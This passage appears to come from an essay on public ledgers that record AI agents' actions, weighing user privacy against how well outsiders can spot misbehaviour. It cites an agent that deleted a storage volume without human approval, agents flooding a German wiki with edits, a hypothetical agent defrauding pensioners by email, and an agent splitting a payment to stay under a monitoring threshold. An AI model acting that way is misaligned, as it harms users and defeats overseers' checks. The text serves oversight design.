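Hidden entries protect users but give volunteers little to search. How much this matters depends on the kind of action. Ayer found Symantec's bad certificates by searching for the words "test" and "example", which hashes would have concealed. On the German wiki, the posting rate alone would have suggested a machine, but the researchers needed the text and the usernames to connect the activity to OpenAI.

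A public record can sometimes be useful without names. Investigators traced the cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit using amounts, times and addresses. A record of the PocketOS deletion could likewise have alerted readers with three facts that identify no customer: the agent deleted a storage volume, it was working on a test task, and no human had approved the deletion.

An operator could therefore publish a few fixed fields for each action and only a commitment to the rest. Duan and colleagues' model guessed poorly from tool names, which suggests that this would protect users fairly well, provided the fields did not list the websites an agent visited. Volunteers could find unapproved deletions and unusual bursts of activity, but not an agent that emails pensioners about a fake investment, because its "sent email" entries would look the same as an honest agent's.

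Another compromise is to publish entries after 30 days. This would give victims time for repairs and protect business plans, but it would do little for the privacy of someone with a chronic illness. On the German wiki, the entries for the first posts, made on 24 May, would have become readable on 23 June, the day after the main activity stopped. That would have been too late for the moderator to use them to delete posts in time, but the delay would not have hindered the researchers who identified the agents in late August.

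Weekly totals for each operator would protect individuals better and would still have shown the wiki's surge of 13,000 edits. But they would hide a single catastrophic deletion among thousands of routine ones, and nobody could use them to check whether a particular customer's complaint was true.

Vetted readers could see full entries under a duty of confidentiality. This fits the EDPB's preference for blockchains with controlled access, which it favors because they make it clearer who is responsible for the data. But an operator that chose the readers could exclude its critics. Even an independent body might not have admitted the people who found the stray agents, who included a former quantitative trader and hobbyists on Discord. Outsiders would also have to trust the readers' conclusions, as they do with the investigators OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack.

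A ledger could instead publish only high-risk actions, such as large payments, deletions and changes to an agent's permissions. This would keep most users' errands private and give volunteers much less to read. But someone has to set the threshold, and an agent could split a $10,000 payment into twenty smaller ones to stay below it. The wiki posts would probably have fallen below any threshold too, since each was only an edit to a page that hardly anyone read.
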